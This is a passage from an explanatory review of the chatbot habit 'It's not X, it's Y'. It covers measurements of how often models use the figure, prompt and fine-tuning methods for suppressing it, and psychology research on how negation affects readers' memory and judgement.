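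The pattern also varies by language. When the same three models wrote argumentative essays in Italian, they used the figure 57 times per 10,000 words, nearly five times the human rate of about 12. In English, the index for argument was only 1.3. The Italian human rate comes from a single author, the eighteenth-century jurist Cesare Beccaria. Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, reports that Boggia, a teacher and trainer who founded Binatomy, calls his measurements pilot-scale first signals.

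### Tricolons and performed doubt

The second study covers one genre but many more devices. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 75 argumentative texts by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four models: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human texts predate ChatGPT and come from outlets such as *Aeon* and Medium. Each model-written text answers a question based on the topic of an expert text.

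A language model then labelled rhetorical devices and two kinds of epistemic marker. Genuine markers point to evidence or show how sure the writer is, as in "probably" or "judging by the biopsy results". Performed markers sound cautious without identifying what is uncertain, as in "deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers".

| Feature | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricolons per text | 3.73 | 4.87 | 7.13 |
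| Rhetorical questions per text | 5.55 | 5.11 | 2.28 |
| Correctio per text | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Performed markers per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Genuine markers per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |

The models' heavy use of tricolons agrees with The Economist's finding for ChatGPT and Claude. The models' texts had about 13% more sentences than the experts' texts, so the models used 1.7 times as many tricolons per sentence, slightly lower than the 1.9 times per text.

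The result for *correctio* is weak evidence about "it's not X, it's Y", because Bakhshi uses the term for writers who openly revise their own wording, as in "or rather" (epanorthosis in the classical sense). The study has no category for corrective antithesis. The labelling model may have counted some corrective antitheses as chiasmus, since the study's example of chiasmus is "We do not ask what language knows; we ask what language does".

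The prompt may explain some of the other differences. It included instructions to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", which the human writers were not given. Bakhshi thinks the last instruction made performed doubt less common, so ordinary model output would contain even more of it. The instruction could equally have encouraged vague remarks about complexity. Such instructions can affect style: in the UltraFeedback data, an instruction to be honest made "not X but Y" more common. Bakhshi had no comparison texts from models prompted without the uncertainty instruction.

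Genuine doubt is also hard to tell from performed doubt, and nobody checked the language model's labels against human ones. "It depends on how one defines causation" is one of Bakhshi's examples of performed doubt, but it could be a useful warning if the writer then gives two definitions.

### Does the score measure a mismatch?

Bakhshi combines these counts into a score called form-meaning divergence, which is meant to show how far a text's rhetoric exceeds its support:

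score = rhetorical devices × performed markers / (genuine markers + 1)

All three quantities are rates per sentence. The average score was 0.009 for experts, 0.012 for non-experts and 0.017 for models. Bakhshi concludes that the models' rhetoric is consistently stronger than their stated knowledge supports.

The score depends mostly on performed doubt, so the numbers don't support that reading. Genuine markers barely affect the score, since the denominator averages 1.28 for experts and 1.24 for models, a difference of about 3%. Performed markers are twice as common in the models' texts, and the score is almost twice as high.

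The models also don't seem to use more rhetoric overall. The only rhetorical devices that differed significantly between the groups were tricolons, rhetorical questions and *correctio*. Together these average 9.7 per text for experts and 9.6 for models, because the experts used fewer tricolons but more rhetorical questions.

The formula also fails on Bakhshi's own example of overclaiming, which begins "Without question, sleep deprivation impairs attention" and calls the consequences "nothing short of profound". The sentence is full of rhetoric but has no performed doubt, and because the formula multiplies the two, it scores zero. So does the cautious sentence about the same research that Bakhshi offers as a contrast. The formula counts words such as "certainly" and "clearly" as genuine markers, so a writer could lower the score by sounding more certain.

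Testing for mismatch would require checking how well the evidence supports each claim. Bakhshi's counts show only that these models, given this prompt, wrote more tricolons and more vague expressions of doubt than the human writers did.

### A one-line instruction

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to stop, as OpenAI suggested when it recommended custom instructions. Boggia tested this with 72 Italian texts by the same three Claude models. Half came from a neutral prompt, and half from a prompt with an added line that asked the model to write affirmatively and avoid constructions that deny one thing to assert something grander, with examples.

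| Genre | Neutral prompt | With the instruction | Reduction | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% | 0.03 |
| Argumentative essays | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% | 0.004 |
| Promotional texts | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% | 0.43 |

The densities are again uses per 10,000 words. Boggia notes that the instruction brought the models back to roughly the human rate, which he puts at about 14 for speeches and 12 for argument. This is true of their average, but not of any single model. Sonnet and Opus stopped using the figure, while Haiku used it about half as often as before. If the three models wrote similar amounts, Haiku's density was still about 33 in speeches and 52 in essays.

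Other research shows that models vary in how well they follow such instructions. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) told four models to avoid em dashes and formatting such as headings. The rate of em dashes in Claude Opus 4.6's essays fell from 8.46 per 1,000 words to zero, but GPT-4.1's fell only from 11.51 to 3.86. Newer OpenAI models, however, use few em dashes even without being told to avoid them.

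Naming the banned wording can also backfire. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 prompts with obvious one-word answers and forbade the obvious word, for example by asking for the capital of France without "Paris". The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when the word's original probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was at least 80%. In 27% of the prompts where the instruction failed, the instruction had made the forbidden word more likely.

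This test is harder than Boggia's, because "the capital of France" has only one good answer, while a writer can nearly always avoid a corrective contrast. Still, it suggests that telling a model to "state what you mean directly" may be safer than giving it a list of banned phrases. Boggia's instruction included both, so we can't tell from his results which part worked.

Boggia also tried two methods that process finished texts. Generating six versions and keeping the one with the fewest corrections cut the density from 59.9 to 20.9. Having the model rewrite its draft affirmatively cut it to zero. The first result is partly guaranteed, because he used the same kind of count to choose the version and to measure the improvement. Both methods require extra computation, and he did not measure whether any of his instructions changed the content.

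### An adapter with adjustable strength

Developers who have access to a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, can change the habit itself. Boggia used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a table of weights W, the adapted model uses

W + α × B × A

where B and A are two much smaller tables. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B has 4,000 rows and 32 columns, A has 32 rows and 4,000 columns, and together they hold only 256,000. The user can change α, the strength of the adapter, without any further training. At α = 0 the model behaves as before, and at α = 1 the adapter has its full effect.

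Boggia's first attempt, which used DPO, slightly increased the figure's density. He then used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate 797 plainly worded Italian answers. At full strength, the adapter cut the density of emphatic corrections from 75.4 to 1.7 per 10,000 words. The table shows a separate run in which he varied the adapter's strength.

| Strength α | Speeches | Promotional texts | Argument |
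|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |
| Human rate (approximate) | 14 | – | 12 |

At a strength of 0.75, the model matches the human rate in argument but never uses the figure in speeches. It would match the human rate in speeches at a strength between 0.25 and 0.5, but at those strengths its rate in argument is still about three times the human rate. The operator would therefore need a different setting for each genre and have to know which genre a user wanted.

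The rise to 96.0 in promotional texts suggests that a weak adapter can worsen the habit before reducing it. The rise could also be noise, since each cell of the table covers only 12 texts from two prompts.

Boggia read some of the adapted model's texts and found them coherent and on topic. He names content drift as the main risk, meaning that the adapter might also remove useful corrections or change what the text says, but he has not measured it. The results come from a small open model, and Boggia has not shown that a similar adapter would work on the much larger commercial models whose style people complain about.

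### Antislop: going back and choosing again

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, offer two tools for removing overused wording. The first, a sampler, works while the model is writing:

1. The model generates text as usual, and the sampler checks it against a list of banned words, phrases and patterns.
2. When a complete banned pattern appears, the sampler goes back to the pattern's first token.
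3. It lowers that token's probability and lets the model choose again.

The ban multiplies a word's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is the strength of the ban. At s = 0.2 this divides the probability by 100, and at s = 1 by ten billion. Under a weaker ban, the model can still use a word that has no good alternative. For example, if a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, "tapestry" may start with a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "mural", with 0.0005. A ban at s = 0.2 lowers "tapestry" to 0.0099, which is still about 20 times the probability of "mural", so the model keeps it.

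This works less well for corrections. The sampler uses the probability a model gives a banned phrase as the measure of whether the phrase is needed, and a model with a bad habit may give "not just" a high probability where no correction is needed.

Paech and colleagues use regular expressions, which describe patterns with variable parts, to ban "it's not X, it's Y". This reduced the figure's frequency to zero in the small model Qwen3-4B, which was almost inevitable because the sampler blocks the kind of pattern that the researchers count. One of the published expressions would also match "She was not hungry. It was late", where the second sentence doesn't correct the first.

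The sampler did not harm writing quality in tests on Gemma 3 12B, another open model. Its main side effect is that it slows generation, cutting the text produced per second by 69% with 1,000 banned items and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues describe these as worst cases because most users would need far shorter lists.

### Training a model to avoid banned phrases

Their second tool, final token preference optimization (FTPO), avoids the slowdown by training the model on the sampler's corrections. Each example contains the text before a banned phrase, the phrase's first token, and several plausible alternatives to that token. For instance, training makes "Elara" less likely after "Once upon a time, Princess" and names such as "Nadia" and "Freya" more likely. Once an alternative outscores the rejected token by a set margin, training stops widening the gap between them. It also penalises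 changes to the scores of all other tokens.

The next table compares FTPO with DPO on the same examples from Gemma 3 12B. An AI judge scored writing quality out of 100. Lexical diversity measures how varied the vocabulary is, with the original model set at 100.

| Model | Banned items removed | Writing quality | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 items | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
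| FTPO, 8,000 items | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 items | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 items | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

FTPO removed more of the banned wording than DPO did and caused much less damage. In another run, Paech and colleagues effectively switched off one of its safeguards, the stopping margin, and the quality score fell to 19.6 and the model began repeating single words. Llama 3.3 70B was more easily damaged by the training, so they trained only its final layer, which removed 66% of the banned items.

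These results don't show that FTPO can remove corrective antithesis. The lists contain overused words and short phrases from fiction, and the published settings for the 2,000-item list leave the "not X, but Y" patterns off. The tests also cover only creative writing, where a model can easily replace one princess's name with another, but replacing a contrast often means rethinking the sentence.

### Removing the figure or matching the human rate

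Boggia argues that models should use corrections as often as people do in each genre, since corrections can make an argument clearer and more honest. A model that never says what something isn't would struggle to correct a user's mistake. His full-strength adapter, his rewriting method and a strict Antislop ban all push the rate below the human one.

The human rate is not an ideal target either, because it depends on whose writing researchers choose. In the eight published essays that Freeburg used as a human baseline, em dashes ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 per 1,000 words. If corrective contrasts varied as much, any single target would be rather arbitrary.

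Matching a rate also doesn't ensure that the useful corrections are kept. Suppose a model writes 40 corrections per 10,000 words, and half are useful, roughly the share that *Not X, but When* found in Mandarin. If a remedy removes corrections at random until 12 remain, about six of those will be unneeded and about 14 useful ones will be gone. Removing only the unneeded ones would leave 20, which is above the target but better for the reader. To do this, a remedy would have to check each correction against its context, as that study's annotators did.

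### The same contrast in other words

A model that learns to avoid one wording of a rhetorical figure may still use the same figure in different words. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes a similar problem with a different kind of style. The instructions for an AI companion called Lita prohibited poetic language and listed words to avoid. Lita mostly avoided those words, but users still noticed a lyrical manner, and one complained of "a strong fixation on sound". This observation comes from a single open model.

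Corrective phrases don't always return in this way. When Claude Opus 5.5 removed "rather than" clauses from its research papers, it seldom replaced them with another contrast. But nobody had told it to avoid the phrase, so the result may not hold for a model that has been told to. Neither Boggia nor Paech and colleagues report whether other corrective phrases became more common after they suppressed the main ones.

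In the savings answer, "Saving money isn't about discipline. It's about design" could become "Saving money is about design rather than discipline". The new sentence contains no "not", so it would pass both Boggia's count and the Antislop patterns, but it keeps the original's false dichotomy.

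## Effects on readers' comprehension and judgement

Rewording a corrective contrast is worth the effort only if the figure harms readers beyond annoying them. It might make a text harder to follow, leave readers remembering the wrong idea, or make a weak claim sound true. The evidence for these effects is mostly indirect because it comes from experiments on other kinds of sentence, and many of those experiments predate chatbots.

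### Constructions that slow readers down

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) looked for constructions that psychologists already associate with difficult reading. They collected casual chats, bug-fixing sessions and school essays from nine recent models in the Claude, GPT-5.6, GLM and Kimi families, and some of the same material from five small open models. The table shows most of the features they measured.

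| Construction | Example from a model | Source of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | Readers must reclassify the word |
| Lifeless subject with a verb that suits a living one | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | Readers expect a person or animal |
| Relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | The object comes before its verb, with nothing to mark the clause |
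| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | Readers must work out which nouns belong together |
| Long dependency | "A cat who can always get up and away is a much calmer cat" | Readers must hold "cat" in memory until "is" |

They also counted word pairs that never occur in a large reference collection, since people read unpredictable words more slowly.

To separate wording from content, Clark and colleagues used software to translate each sentence into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves the meaning but changes the words. If a construction is less common after translation, the content probably didn't require it. For nearly all the recent models, rare word pairs were more frequent in the originals than in the paraphrases. For most models, the originals also had more nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and relative clauses without "that". Stacked nouns and long grammatical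 dependencies were more common in the originals of chats and coding sessions, but mostly not in those of essays.

Translation software tends to produce common wording, so almost any text should come back plainer. But text from the small Llama models changed little, which suggests that translation alone doesn't account for the whole difference. Among the Olmo models, the effect was larger for the instruction-tuned model than for the base model, and largest for the reasoning model.

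The comparison with human writers is weaker. All nine recent models used more rare word pairs and more inanimate subjects than people did, but the people in that comparison were American school students, whose wording is probably simpler than most adults'. For chats, the human baseline was film and television subtitles, which contain a lot of short dialogue. The habits also vary between versions of a model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, although only eight of the differences were clear.

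Clark and colleagues infer the difficulty from earlier research on each construction and did not test human readers. They note that the effect of AI prose on comprehension "has received little academic attention". They also did not measure corrective antithesis. The savings answer, "Saving money isn't about discipline. It's about design", has short sentences, common words and none of the constructions in the table. If it is hard to process, the negation is the most likely reason.

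Their second experiment was about causes. They suspect that training on mathematics and code encourages models to pack information tightly, since a correct answer earns its reward whether or not it is pleasant to read. To test the idea, they trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences and subtracted λ points for every token. Both "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong" counted as correct. At the optimum, the effect of the penalty is

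log odds of the short version = log odds before training + λ × tokens saved / β

where β is again the strength of the KL penalty. With λ at 0.1 and β at 0.04, two of the values they tried, saving one token would multiply the odds of the short version by exp(2.5), or about 12.

The model used the short versions more as λ rose. With no KL penalty, it left out "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions it had trained on. It also left out "that" more often in other places where the word is optional, such as after "sure". The shift towards short versions extended to only one of four unrelated constructions, and only without the KL penalty.

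This makes it plausible that pressure for short answers produces dense prose, but it should also discourage corrective contrasts. A model could nearly halve the savings answer by deleting the sentence about discipline. The common complaints that chatbots write too densely and use too many contrasts may therefore have different causes.

### Does the rejected idea stick?

Joshua Gonzales, a doctoral student in management at the University of Guelph, argues in the April 2026 opinion article *Slanguage* that "It's not X, it's Y" distorts how people process and remember information. According to Gonzales, someone who reads "This isn't marketing, it's a movement" has to think about marketing first. The reader then stores "marketing" in memory as something negated, but can easily forget the negation.

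He relies mainly on two experiments, which he dates to 2003 and 2004 but doesn't name. The first appears to come from Kaup and Zwaan's *Effects of Negation and Situational Presence on the Accessibility of Text Information* (2003). Students read short stories in which one sentence mentioned a colour. A colour word such as "pink" then appeared on the screen, and the students pressed a key to show whether it had been in the story. A fast response suggests the idea is still active in the reader's mind. One group of 48 students saw the word half a second after finishing the sentence, and another 48 saw it after a second and a half. The table gives average response times in milliseconds.

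| Sentence | Is she wearing it? | After 500 ms | After 1,500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sam was relieved that Laura was wearing her pink dress." | Yes | 727 | 770 |
| "Sam wished that Laura was not wearing her pink dress." | Yes | 776 | 787 |
| "Sam wished that Laura was wearing her pink dress." | No | 751 | 807 |
| "Sam was relieved that Laura was not wearing her pink dress." | No | 763 | 827 |

After half a second, students responded about 30 milliseconds more slowly if the sentence had contained "not". After a second and a half, "not" made no clear difference, but they responded about 40 milliseconds more slowly if Laura wasn't wearing the dress.

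Gonzales says the study shows that readers retain the negated idea at first and need time to let go of it. That is partly right, because whether the dress was there affected responses only after the longer delay. But "not" made the colour less accessible at the short delay, so the experiment provides no evidence that negation draws attention to the rejected word.

The timing is also uncertain. When Kaup and Zwaan analysed both groups together, they found no reliable evidence that the pattern changed between the two delays. They also point out that "wished" implies a negative, so "wished that Laura was not wearing" contains two negatives. At the half-second delay, students may have responded slowly only because they were still working out a complicated sentence.

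Other experiments that Kaup and Zwaan describe in the same article support Gonzales better. People read sentences such as "There was no eagle in the sky" and then saw a picture of an eagle. They recognised the eagle faster if its wings were outstretched, as in flight, than if its wings were folded. The readers seem to have pictured a flying eagle before rejecting that image. Later researchers have questioned whether this happens with every negative sentence, because much depends on what readers expect from the context.

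Gonzales also cites Daniel Wegner's 1987 experiment, in which people told not to think about a white bear mentioned it more than once a minute. The comparison is loose because Wegner's participants were trying to suppress a thought, which readers of "This isn't marketing" don't have to do.

### How readers lose the "not"

The second experiment is stronger evidence. In Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004), *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"*, 224 students read descriptions such as "Tom is not a tidy person" and judged whether various behaviours fitted them. Some students saw only traits with an obvious opposite, such as "tidy" and "messy", while others saw only traits without one, such as "romantic" or "responsible". After five minutes of word puzzles, the students saw each person's name and behaviours again and had to write down the original description. The table shows what they remembered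 of the negative descriptions.

| Trait | Kept the meaning | Lost the "not" |
|---|---|---|
| With an obvious opposite | 83% | 14% |
| Without an obvious opposite | 62% | 38% |

In the remaining 3% of cases, students turned a description such as "not warm" into "not cold".

Gonzales reports the 38% accurately as "more than a third". That figure understates the effect of the word "not", because half the students never saw it in the negative descriptions and instead saw a red background showing that a description was false. Among those who read "not", the averages were 45% for traits without an obvious opposite and 10% for the others. Ordinary forgetting can't easily explain this, since students wrongly added a "not" to only 6% of the positive descriptions of traits without an obvious opposite.

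Mayo and colleagues think that readers handle a denied trait differently depending on whether it has a ready opposite. They can turn "not tidy" into "messy" and remember that. "Romantic" has no such opposite, so they store "romantic" and attach the negation. An earlier experiment with 51 students, using mostly traits that didn't fall clearly into either group, found a similar effect on speed. After a negative description, students were quicker to reject a behaviour typical of the denied trait than to accept one that fitted its absence.

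### When the sentence supplies an alternative

That experiment described people only by what they were not. A corrective antithesis also gives the reader something to remember in place of X, and having a ready alternative seems to have helped the students who read "not tidy". If "movement" helps readers as "messy" did, they should forget the "not" far less often than Gonzales suggests.

His final comparison avoids this problem by using only the first half of the figure. He argues that readers of "I am a movement builder" remember "movement builder", while readers of "This isn't marketing" remember "marketing". But the full contrast also mentions the movement, so its readers could remember that too.

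Sentences that affirm one thing and deny another are closer to the chatbot's figure. Kaup and Zwaan report earlier research in which people read "Every weekend, Mary bakes bread but no cookies for the children" and then responded faster to "bread" than to "cookies". In *Negation and its impact on the accessibility of text information*, Kaup found that this effect depends on what the sentence describes. It was larger for sentences about making things than for sentences about destroying them. If John builds a castle but not a church, the church never exists, whereas if Sarah burns letters but not photographs, the photographs still exist at the end. Both kinds of sentence give readers a clear alternative, and the rejected item tends to become less accessible in memory.

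These sentences put the denial last, as in "Y, not X". When a chatbot writes "It's not X, it's Y", readers process the denial before they know the alternative. This difference in order may matter, as may whether the denial and its replacement are in separate sentences.

Y is also rarely the opposite of X. "Messy" means much the same as "not tidy", but a movement can involve plenty of marketing, so remembering "movement" isn't the same as remembering that marketing was ruled out. Readers of the savings answer might likewise remember "design" and, separately, "not discipline". If they later forgot the "not", they would remember that saving depends on discipline and design, which is closer to the truth than the chatbot's answer.

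The risk would be greater if X were false and Y didn't rule it out. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient, "This tablet isn't an antibiotic. It's for your stomach." If the patient forgets the "not", they could end up believing that the tablet is an antibiotic for stomach trouble. With "The meeting isn't on Tuesday. It's on Wednesday", a reader who remembers Wednesday can tell that Tuesday is wrong.

Explicitly denying a false claim also has benefits that simply stating the correct one lacks. In the five experiments of *Correction of Evident Falsehood Requires Explicit Negation*, Weil, Schul and Mayo found that people were more likely to correct false information in their minds when it was explicitly negated. This strengthens the case for pointing out a user's mistaken assumption as well as giving practical advice.

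Replacing the whole contrast with a bare "not X" would be worse still. In *Is your coffee 'not hot' or 'cold'?* (2024), Arianna Zuanazzi of New York University and colleagues found that putting "not" before an adjective weakens its meaning without fully reversing it, so "not hot" could still mean warm. Adding "it's cold" removes the ambiguity, which is a practical reason for the second half of the figure.

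Gonzales thinks that repetition makes the problem worse, because each new post in the same form gives readers something else to forget. But Mayo, Schul and Rosenthal (2014), in *If you negate, you may forget*, found that repeating information in a negated form left people with a worse memory of it than repeating it in an affirmative form. Readers of a feed full of contrasts could therefore forget only the word "not", or they could forget the whole idea.

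### Does a well-turned sentence seem truer?

Critics of the savings answer suspect that the figure makes an unsupported claim sound like a conclusion, as Aristotle thought antithesis could. Psychologists have found similar effects with rhyme.

McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, took 30 unfamiliar rhyming sayings, such as "Woes unite foes", and replaced one of the rhyming words to make non-rhyming versions, such as "Woes unite enemies". Sixty students each saw ten sayings that rhymed and 20 that didn't. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated how accurately each saying described human behaviour and how easy it was to understand. The rhyming sayings averaged 6.38 for accuracy, and the two kinds of non-rhyming version averaged 5.15 and 5.33. Ratings for ease of understanding hardly differed. When asked afterwards whether sayings that rhyme are more accurate, all 60 students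 said no.

*Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that the advantage of rhyme shrank when people were warned to distinguish a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning. The effect therefore seems to depend partly on inattention.

Chiasmus, which repeats elements in reverse order, is closer to antithesis. In *Beauty and truth, truth and beauty*, Kara-Yakoubian, Walker and colleagues (2020) tested the kind that reverses the same words, as in "Success is getting what you want. Happiness is wanting what you get." The plain version ended the two sentences with "wish" and "receive", which kept the meaning but removed the repetition. They compared the average accuracy ratings of the two versions in four studies with 797 participants.

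| Study | Reversed wording | Plain wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.28 | 6.08 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 5.04 | 5.00 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 4.76 | 4.69 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 4.85 | 4.71 | 0.14 |

The differences in studies 1, 3 and 4 were statistically significant, but all four differences were tiny, the largest being about 0.09 standard deviations. A single sentence of this kind would hardly ever change anyone's mind, though a small effect could add up across millions of chatbot answers.

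In the fourth study, participants judged the reversed sentences about a tenth faster, and this speed partly explained the higher ratings. Schwarz (2023) reviews many such findings and attributes them to processing fluency, the feeling that something is easy to take in. People can mistake that feeling for a sign that a statement is true.

A corrective antithesis could be more or less fluent than a plain statement, so its effect is hard to predict. Negation takes longer to process. In experiments by Mayo and colleagues, students took longer over a negative description than a positive one even when a red background was the only difference between them. "It isn't about discipline, it's about design" might therefore feel less fluent, and so less true, than "it's about design" alone. But the parallel wording and repeated "d" may make the contrast easier to process, as may familiarity with the pattern.

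Like the savings answer, the sayings in the rhyme study are vague generalisations that readers can't easily check. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh suggest that people fall back on style when they lack the evidence or motivation to examine a claim, and someone who asks a chatbot for advice often lacks the evidence. But "Woes unite enemies" makes the same claim as the rhyming original, whereas "Saving money is about design" drops the claim about discipline. If readers rated the full contrast as more accurate, they might simply be agreeing that discipline matters less than people think.

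### An experiment on readers

None of these experiments compared a complete corrective antithesis ("not X but Y") with the same advice stated plainly. A direct test would need at least three versions of each answer: the correction, Y alone, and Y with a reason. A fourth version, the correction with a reason, would show whether any effect of the contrast disappears once the writer supports the claim.

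| | No reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Y alone | "Saving money is about design." | "Saving money is about design. If your bank moves money on payday, you will be less tempted to spend it." |
| Correction | "Saving money isn't about discipline. It's about design." | The same two sentences, followed by the reason about payday |

Researchers could write 40 questions of this kind, on subjects from sleep to gardening, and show each participant every question once. The version of the answer would rotate between participants, so each person would see ten answers of each type. After each answer, participants would respond to four questions.

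| What it measures | Question for the reader | Result that would support the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that others hold X | "What share of people think saving is about discipline?" | Higher estimates after a correction |
| Perceived insight | "How well does the writer understand saving, compared with most people?" | Higher ratings after a correction, even without a reason |
| Confidence | "How sure are you that design matters for saving?" | More confidence after a correction than after Y alone |
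| Ability to spot a weak argument | "Does the reason support the advice?" | More mistakes after a correction |

The first measure has some support from research on speakers. *Negation as a tool for conveying mental models* argues that "the ball isn't red" implies the speaker thought red was worth considering. Its four experiments found that people use more negations when they need to convey such expectations, such as when explaining their politics to a member of the opposing party. The new experiment would test whether readers infer those expectations. Just mentioning discipline might also raise their estimates, so some answers should mention it without rejecting it, as in "Saving takes design as well as discipline."

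The confidence question covers only design because negation itself can affect confidence. In a conference poster, Maimone (2019) reports that people's confidence in judging a statement can depend on the mental process its structure evokes, regardless of its content. Asking every participant about the same positive claim would avoid comparing confidence in an affirmation with confidence in a denial.

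For the fourth measure, half the reasons should be sound and half weak. A weak reason might be circular, such as "A well-designed savings plan is one that helps you save." Counting how many weak reasons people catch would not be enough, because a reader who objects to everything would catch them all. Psychologists deal with this by calculating a sensitivity score:

sensitivity = z(share of weak reasons rejected) − z(share of sound reasons rejected)

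Here z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a normal curve. Suppose that after Y alone, readers reject 70% of the weak reasons and 20% of the sound ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.4. If they rejected 60% and 13% after a correction, sensitivity would stay at about 1.4, and the contrast would only have made them more lenient. If they rejected 60% and 20%, sensitivity would fall to about 1.1, meaning they had become worse at telling weak reasons from sound ones.

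A surprise memory test at the end could check Gonzales's claim. After a few minutes of puzzles, participants would say whether each answer had recommended discipline, design or both. If readers tend to forget the "not" even when the sentence supplies an alternative, those who read the corrections should choose "both" more often than those who read only Y.

"Discipline" and "design" begin with the same sound, so the savings answer would be a poor test item unless other questions avoided alliteration. A correction is also longer than Y alone, so some plain answers should contain a neutral clause of the same length, as in the reward-model test by Zamaraeva and colleagues.

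*Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026) describes how people have come to treat certain stylistic habits as signs of machine authorship. A participant who recognises "It's not X, it's Y" might rate the answer lower for that reason alone, which could hide any boost the figure gives. To test this, researchers could tell half the participants that a financial adviser wrote the answers and the other half that a chatbot did. If the figure raised ratings only for answers attributed to the adviser, readers' opinion of AI would be limiting the figure's effect.

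Half the answers would contain the figure, so participants would soon notice it. Comparing the first few answers with the last few would show whether repetition makes people more sceptical. If the user mentioned discipline in half of the questions, the study could also compare corrections that the context calls for with ones that it doesn't.

The study would have to be large if the effects resemble those of chiasmus. Researchers need roughly 16/d² independent judgements of each of two versions for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between them. Detecting the largest difference that Kara-Yakoubian and colleagues found, 0.09, would require about 2,000 judgements per version, and detecting the smallest significant one, 0.04, about 9,000. If each person made ten judgements per version, the study would need between 200 and 900 participants. These numbers are only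 a rough guide because judgements by the same person aren't independent. The test of weak arguments would need more people because it uses only the answers that give a reason.

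## Effects on people who write with AI

People who write with a chatbot put their names to its phrasing and sometimes its opinions. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking volunteers to write essays with or without AI, and by having models revise essays that students had already written.

### Essays on money and happiness

In the first study, 100 native English speakers in the United States each received $8 to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" Of these, 45 were randomly assigned to write without AI. The other 55 could use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, as much or as little as they liked.

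The researchers classed 28 of the 55 as light users, who had generated less than 40% of their text with the model, and the other 27 as heavy users. Many of the light users only looked things up or asked for feedback. GPT-4o then judged whether each essay was for, against or neutral.

The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy AI users than among people who wrote without AI. This increase is relative: if 40% of the essays written without AI were neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would be. Heavy users also considered their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote without AI.

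### Did the model cause the neutrality?

Abdulhai and colleagues call the study a randomised controlled trial, but they randomised only access to the model, and participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write their essays, and they might have written neutral essays without it.

Randomisation still allows a check. It makes the two groups similar at the start, so about half of those who wrote alone would presumably have been heavy users if they had been given the model. Suppose neither light nor heavy use affects neutrality, and call the neutral share without AI c and the light users' share L. Then

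c = (27/55) × 1.689c + (28/55) × L

which makes L about a third of c. In the example above, only about 13% of light users' essays would be neutral, compared with 40% of those written without AI. A light-user share close to 40% would suggest that the model had an effect. Abdulhai and colleagues do report that light users' essays resembled those written without AI in overall meaning, but that is only indirect evidence about neutrality.

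A cleaner test would compare all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not, but it would need many more participants because light users would dilute any effect. If only heavy users were affected, access would raise the neutral share from 40% to about 54%, and detecting that reliably would take roughly 200 people per group.

The published transcripts fit either explanation. One heavy user asked for an introduction arguing that people need some money but that money alone can't bring happiness. The user specified this balanced position, but a list of ideas the model had just supplied may have prompted it. Another asked for an objective paragraph, then a subjective one, then one that respected both.

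Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the neutral essays fail to convey what their writers think. But their questionnaires did not ask participants what they thought about money and happiness, before or after writing. Some participants may have had no firm view, and others may have changed their minds. The study therefore can't show whether writing with AI affected anyone's reasoning.

The same uncertainty affects their analysis of peer reviews for ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. They chose 9,000 papers that each had one review by a person and one that Pangram's software classed as AI-generated. The AI reviews gave slightly higher scores (4.43 on average, against 4.13) and criticised clarity less than half as often. Differences between papers can't explain this, but reviewers who have a chatbot write their reviews may be less demanding anyway.

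### Asking a model to fix the grammar

The revision experiment avoids this problem because the researchers ran the models themselves, on the same drafts that people had revised. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received expert feedback and revised their work. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the original drafts and the feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

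They compared meanings using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short distance in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction.

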